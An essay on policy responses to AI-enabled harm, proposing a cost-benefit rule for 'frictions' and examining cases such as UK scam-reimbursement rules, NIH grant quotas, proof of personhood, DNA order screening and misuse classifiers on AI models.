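In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they would rather make society resilient to harm than restrict access to AI. Resilience here means reducing both the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, causes damage and the amount of damage when something does go wrong. They favor early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. Most of these policies would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about where AI is heading.

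They argue that limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Malicious people can ignore a licensing rule, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce it. Limits also concentrate the market, and if everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one affects everybody. They also point out that controls on dangerous biological materials work just as well against a terrorist who used AI as against one who used a library.

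Those controls are also deliberate frictions, so the disagreement is about where to put friction. Narayanan and Kapoor would put it close to the harm. This works well when a later step is the main obstacle, as physical work may still be for biological weapons, but less well when a program can do its damage within minutes of a model writing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that automated searches for software flaws will tend to favor defenders. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on that, though one incident can't show which side will benefit more in the long run. Defenses also take time to build, and a temporary restriction can provide some of that time.

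### A decision rule

To decide about a particular friction, an analyst has to estimate what a replacement would do. It is worth having when

*H* × (1 − *d*) > *L* + *R*

where *H* is the harm it would prevent in a year, *d* the share of that harm that offenders would cause in some other way, *L* the loss to honest people, and *R* the running cost. All four are differences from the present, with AI in use, because going back to the world before AI isn't one of the options.

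The loss to honest people includes the lawful things they give up and the time they waste on those they still do. Mowshowitz prefers fees because somebody else receives the money, while an hour lost on an unpleasant phone call benefits nobody. A fee still matters to the person who pays it, so the analyst should also check who pays.

A replacement that passes is better than doing nothing, but a narrower friction or a stronger defense might be better still, so the analyst should choose the option with the largest surplus.

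*Optimal Sludge* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) reports a pilot survey on public benefits in which the overwhelming majority of respondents would let some ineligible people receive benefits in order to reach the eligible ones, unless the number of ineligible people was very high. Some people would still reject any such trade-off and insist on stopping every abuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a stronger objection, that a meaningful probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Estimates of AI risk have neither, so they vary widely. This is a serious problem for disasters that have never happened, but a much smaller one for payment fraud, where banks have years of records.

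### A payment delay and a court fee

Two examples with invented numbers show how the rule works. In one, a bank holds a customer's first payment to any payee for 24 hours if it exceeds $5,000, so that the customer has time to recognize a scam. In the other, a court adds $200 to the fee for filing any case, to discourage baseless lawsuits written by AI.

| One year | Payment delay | Court fee |
|---|---|---|
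| Honest uses | 199,600 payments | 90,000 cases |
| Harmful uses | 400 frauds | 10,000 baseless cases |
| Loss from each harmful use | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Share of harmful uses stopped | 40% | 30% |
| Harm prevented (*H*) | $3.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Share displaced (*d*) | 25% | 20% |
| **Harm prevented after displacement** | **$2.4 million** | **$2.4 million** |
| Loss to honest people (*L*) | $1.0 million | $9.0 million |
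| Running cost (*R*) | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| **Result** | **Gains $0.9 million: passes** | **Loses $6.9 million: fails** |

The delay costs honest customers an average of $3 each in inconvenience, or about $0.6 million in total. It also causes 400 customers to miss a deadline and lose $1,000 each. The court fee leads 5% of honest claimants, or 4,500 people, to give up claims worth an average of $2,000 after subtracting the cost of hearing them.

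Both measures prevent the same amount of harm but differ in what honest people lose. The delay affects 499 honest payments for every fraud, while the fee affects only nine honest cases for every baseless one. But a delayed customer can still make the payment a day later, whereas someone who can't afford the fee loses the whole claim. The delay also hurts scammers more than honest customers, because many scams depend on hurrying the victim. The fee is hardest on people with little money, while somebody who expects to make $5,000 from a baseless lawsuit will still pay $200.

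The delay would fail if more than 53% of the fraud it blocked came back in another form, such as several payments just under $5,000, so displacement is the estimate to check. The bank could do this by introducing the delay for a random half of its customers and comparing total fraud losses between the two halves, including losses on payments too small to be delayed.

Whether the fee passes depends most on how many honest people give up. With the other figures unchanged, it would pass only if fewer than about 1.2% of them did, and the experiment with the mail-in form suggests that people will underestimate this share. If only the number of baseless cases changed, the fee would pass above about 39,000 a year. At that volume the court might also be overloaded, which would increase the harm from each baseless case. Curl and colleagues expect overloaded judges to take longer over cases or leave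 more to their assistants. A fee that fails today could therefore pass later. A fee that applied only to people who file more than ten cases a year might pass already, because few honest claimants would pay it.

### When there is no second chance

A bank that chooses the wrong delay can discover and correct the mistake, and savings in later years can make up for the loss. After a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the mistake or make up for the harm.

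When a harm is very severe, the rule's result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a restriction that costs $1 billion a year would halve its chance. The restriction pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 1 in 5,000. If expert estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the result ranges from a net gain of $4 billion a year to a net loss of almost $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no calculation can resolve this.

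Some harms can't be reversed, which is a reason to lean toward caution. An unnecessary restriction wastes $1 billion a year until someone lifts it, but a restriction added after a catastrophe can't undo it. If better evidence is on the way, it makes sense to keep the restriction until then. Releasing a model for anyone to download is a more serious step than restricting it, because a company can widen access later but can't recall copies that people already have.

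Averages are also misleading when a loss would end everything. A society that accepts a 1% chance of ruin each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, however much it gains in the good years.

Displacement matters less here than it does for fraud. If everyone who would have released a deadly germ turned to guns instead, the number of attacks would stay the same but far fewer people would die. Since *d* is a share of the harm, it would be close to zero.

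Restrictions should target plausible harm scripts, not every disaster someone can imagine, and should make the binding step harder. Bostrom and Ord point out that a change can reduce some risks while increasing others. A rule that keeps biology models from terrorists may also delay a vaccine, and the deaths from that delay should be weighed in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a reason to keep restrictions narrow and publish the evidence for them.

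Restrictions also tend to outlast their reasons, so one meant to last "until the evidence arrives" can easily become permanent. Such a restriction should expire on a fixed date unless someone makes the case for renewing it, and whoever imposes it should state in advance what evidence would end it sooner.

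## Ways to put friction back

Replacing a lost friction means designing a new one. Engineers have done this for years, often without noticing that they shared a method. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects their designs and names the method. A desirably inefficient system does an ordinary technical job in a way that looks wasteful, but the apparent waste protects something that programmers can't easily write into code, such as fairness or trust.

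The main example is IEX, an American stock exchange that routes all communication through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. Brokers usually split a large order into pieces and send them to several exchanges. High-frequency traders, who use very fast connections, could spot one piece arriving, race the rest to the other exchanges and profit from the price rise that followed. Because of the coil, the other pieces arrive before anyone can act on news from IEX. High-frequency traders replied that IEX was being unfair. The delay protects only trades that involve IEX, which handles a small share of the American market.

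A phone's passcode lock is a better model for preventing harm, because its delay grows with each mistake. Someone who mistypes a code once or twice hardly notices the delay, but it greatly slows a thief who tries every code. At ten guesses a second, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 17 minutes. With an hour's wait after each guess, it would take more than a year.

Ohm and Frankle want regulators to borrow the idea, partly because a delay is easy to adjust. They suggest delaying facial recognition results by an hour, so that a predator at a playground couldn't use a child's identity to win the child's trust. A regulator who found an hour too short could extend the delay to eight hours. But the delay would do little against a stalker who photographs a stranger and is willing to wait.

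Any replacement friction therefore has to act on a step that matters to carrying out the harm. It also helps to ask whether each further attempt takes the offender more effort or money, whether AI can easily get past the obstacle, and who else it burdens.

| Design | Step it acts on | Cost of further attempts | Ways past it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing puzzle for each email | Reaching victims | The same each time | Hijacked computers | Busy senders |
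| Payment holds and bank liability | Payment and cashing out | Higher once a bank is suspicious | Foreign accounts, cryptocurrency | Banks; customers with unusual payments |
| Quota | Repetition | Nothing up to the limit, then no more attempts | Extra identities | Prolific honest users |
| Proof of personhood | Opening accounts | One real person for each account | Borrowed credentials | Everyone who has to enroll |
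| Human sign-off | Whatever needs approval | A reviewer's time | Reviewers who stop reading | People waiting for approval |
| DNA screening | Getting materials | Low, unless suppliers share refusals | A careless supplier | Researchers with delayed orders |
| Filters on AI models | Getting advice | Low, unless the company bans the user | Models without filters | All users, through higher costs |

### Postage for email

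In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a "moderately hard, but not intractable" puzzle before the recipient's computer accepted a message. Such puzzles take much longer to solve than to check. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would barely notice the work, while a spammer who sends millions would need many computers.

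Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Spammers then charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and sellers of high-profit goods such as fake medicines could afford that price again. To make spam unprofitable at the higher price, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds, which limits a computer to 2,000 messages a day.

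But many spammers used other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, each message would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve to keep spam to 1% of legitimate email. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, and would need almost six hours to solve the puzzles for them.

Some honest people also send far more email than average, often in a short burst after switching on their computers. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the 43-second puzzle would obstruct 5% of legitimate senders and the 346-second puzzle 13%. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email wasn't viable. According to a post on CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable.

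The post also describes Camp and Liu's proposal to combine the puzzle with a record of each computer's past behavior. They say a computer that starts sending mail for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. Giving newcomers harder puzzles would spare most established senders, but it would still do little against personalized fraud. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, 43 seconds of computing cost a spammer about 0.05 cents. That is enough to ruin a business that earns 0.1 cents per message, but a fraud attempt with a 1% chance of stealing $500 is worth $5 on average.

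### Holding payments and making banks pay

Britain has used delay and liability against authorized push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. Banks there normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they can take up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). Banks don't have to use this power, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation paper *GC24/5* (2024). The hold affects far fewer honest customers than a delay on every large payment would, but it can help only if the bank already suspects fraud.

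Liability gives banks a reason to be suspicious. Since October 7, 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of these scams for up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Before then, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even if its customer was a money mule. The rule therefore gives receiving banks a reason to keep scammers from getting accounts, which they are short of. Victims had recovered £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026).

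Reimbursement by itself only moves a loss from the victim to the banks. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether the rule also reduced fraud. The evaluation estimates that scams through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system, took 21% less money in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks reported new monitoring of incoming payments, more payment holds, and specialist staff who phone customers to talk them out of a scam.

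The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money for their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23% at most. Some of the difference would probably have appeared anyway, because unusually bad figures tend to move back toward the average. The power to hold payments also began in the same month, and its effect can't be separated from the rule's in these figures.

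Scammers could cancel most of the benefit by switching to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad. Losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

| Effect | £ million per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims have reported | +73 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims haven't yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
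| Banks' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net result** | **−4 to +8** |

In terms of the decision rule, this would mean that 43% of the blocked fraud had moved elsewhere. Frontier Economics doesn't know how much of the international increase the rule caused. It thinks the true result is probably positive, since AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud. But the table leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers and any scams that moved to cryptocurrency. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, though they were already growing before the rule.

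PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026) seems to contradict the fall. It reports an increase in 2025, based on data from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. But many of the scams in the 2025 total probably happened before the rule began, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take more than a year to notice.

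There is little sign so far that reimbursement has made people less careful, though this is a common worry. Banks have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, although some told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers had heard of the reimbursement rule, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn about it.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud and that the largest online platforms should have the strongest duties to prevent it. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but they also have a point, because a platform can block a scammer before the victim begins to trust them, while a bank may have to persuade someone who has believed the story for months.

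### Quotas and proof of personhood

A quota limits how often someone can repeat an act, however little effort it takes. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said AI tools had allowed some researchers to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round. Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six a year from each lead researcher. For someone who would otherwise submit 40 in each of three rounds a year, that is a 95% cut, from 120 to six.

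The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, but to enforce that rule it has to recognize AI writing. The quota of six applications a year only requires counting, so it will work just as well when AI writes better. Few researchers had been applying more often than that. The quota will probably hurt researchers with many collaborators most, because an application counts against every lead researcher on it. It also doesn't improve the six applications it allows, and somebody with seven good ideas has to drop one.

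The NIH can count applicants because it knows who they are. A website that allows six messages per account can't stop someone who opens 1,000 accounts from sending 6,000 messages. Many sites used picture puzzles to keep automated programs out, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built a system that solved every Google reCAPTCHA v2 puzzle they tested it on.

Proof of personhood is an attempt to replace those puzzles with a credential. The credential shows that an account belongs to a real person who has only one, preferably without revealing who they are. The best-known scheme is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier codes to check that the person hasn't already enrolled. The person can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that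 they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one.

This protects people from the website, but they still have to trust whoever runs the enrollment. If their iris data is stolen, they can't change their irises as they would a password. Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete what it had gathered there. A government could issue credentials from its existing identity records instead, but that might shut out people without papers, and others might not want the state involved in their online accounts.

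A World credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is writing the messages. A black market in these credentials had appeared by 2023. Even so, requiring them could bring back some of the old need for accomplices. If people sold their credentials for $30 each, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to spend $30,000 and find 1,000 sellers, any of whom might tell others about the operation.

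### Human sign-off

Organizations can also require a person to approve a step before it goes ahead. This adds friction because the reviewer has limited time and can face consequences for approving something harmful. For example, American lawyers have to sign what they file in federal court. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The threat of punishment hasn't stopped the practice, and by late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of court cases with invented material.

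A signature loses its value when the person signing stops reading. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had picked out the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

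AI makes this kind of failure more likely because it gives people more things to approve and makes each one look plausible. If a careful review takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. If that reviewer is sent 480, most of them can't be reviewed carefully. Sign-off works best with a limit on how many items each person may approve, and with occasional planted errors to check that reviewers are still reading.

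### Screening orders for DNA

For biological weapons, an obvious place to add friction is the purchase of materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic sequence from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The researchers had disguised the material, so the study tested how well screening resists evasion and doesn't show that the 36 companies failed to screen at all. The result is still alarming, because a real attacker would also try to avoid detection.

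Better screening at most companies wouldn't be enough. If each of the 38 had an independent 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, a buyer who tried them all would still have an 86% chance of finding one that accepted. But if the first company to refuse warned the others, the buyer might get only one or two tries.

In the United States, screening has been largely voluntary. A federal framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to require it.

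Requiring every supplier to screen would also remove the commercial disadvantage of screening carefully, at least within the countries that adopt the rule. A company that screens carefully pays for staff and delays some honest customers, who can take their business to a less careful competitor.

### Filters on AI models

AI companies face a similar problem with misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic has used one to block material on biological weapons since mid-2025, because people can sometimes get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Amodei says these classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A company that spent $1 billion a year running such a model would save about $50 million by switching the classifiers off.

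Amodei worries that competition will lead companies to drop their classifiers. Some have never adopted them, and he says nothing obliges the others to keep theirs. Each company saves money by dropping its classifiers, while the public bears most of the added danger. He thinks voluntary standards may help, but that government will probably have to act in the end.

Filters at a few companies can still screen requests from many offenders. Hughes and colleagues found that people on cybercrime forums mostly used mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime. A provider can also make repeated attempts harder by closing the accounts of people who keep triggering the filter, if it can stop them from opening new ones.

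A company's filter has no effect on someone who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run themselves. The user can leave out the filter and train away the model's refusals. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a filter on the leading closed model delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. That leaves a little time to strengthen a later safeguard, such as DNA screening.

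### When AI supplies the effort

Asking for more work, such as a longer form or an extra essay, fails to restore friction when AI can do that work too, though it is often the most tempting fix. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this in 2025 using data from Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. Before language models, employers there valued letters tailored to the job, because the effort of writing one was a sign that the applicant was serious and likely to do good work. Tailored letters stopped being a sign of this once AI could write them. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

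An employer who responds by asking for two letters mainly adds work for applicants who write their own without AI. Mowshowitz expects applicants to get noticed only through routes that add friction in new ways. A personal recommendation would be one such route, since the recommender risks their reputation, but it also favors people who already have connections.

### Is it better to charge money?

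A job application illustrates the case for Mowshowitz's principle that a fee is better than wasted time. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer wants only serious applicants. A two-hour form would use up $40,000 of their time, valued at $20 an hour. A $40 fee would cost them the same in total, but the employer could spend the money on reading the applications properly. AI strengthens the case for a fee because it can fill in the form in seconds, but someone still has to pay the $40.

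The fee is harder on people who earn less, though. Someone paid $10 an hour has to work four hours to earn it, while someone paid $100 an hour needs only 24 minutes. Mowshowitz acknowledges that charging people to apply for a job may be socially unacceptable. Criminals may also pay with stolen cards, much as spammers would have solved puzzles on hijacked computers.

Whoever collects a fee may come to depend on the revenue. In 2015 the US Department of Justice found that the city of Ferguson, Missouri, had let its need for revenue from fines shape how its police and courts treated people. An agency funded by fees has a reason to keep the friction after its purpose has gone. A tedious form doesn't create that incentive, because nobody profits from it.

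The principle also needs to distinguish work from waiting. Filling in a form takes up a person's time, but a customer whose bank holds a payment for three days can do other things in the meantime. A fee could not replace the hold, because another £20 will hardly deter someone who is about to send a scammer £10,000.

A refundable deposit may be the best form of payment, because honest people get most of it back. In the early 2000s, an email company called IronPort ran a program called Bonded Sender, in which bulk mailers put up money and lost some of it if too many recipients complained. Suppose each message from a stranger requires a $1 deposit, which the recipient keeps if the message is junk. An honest sender who loses one deposit in 100 pays an average of one cent per message, while a scammer who loses nine in ten pays 90 cents. It is hard to decide what counts as junk, though, because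 recipients who can keep the dollar have a reason to call every message junk.
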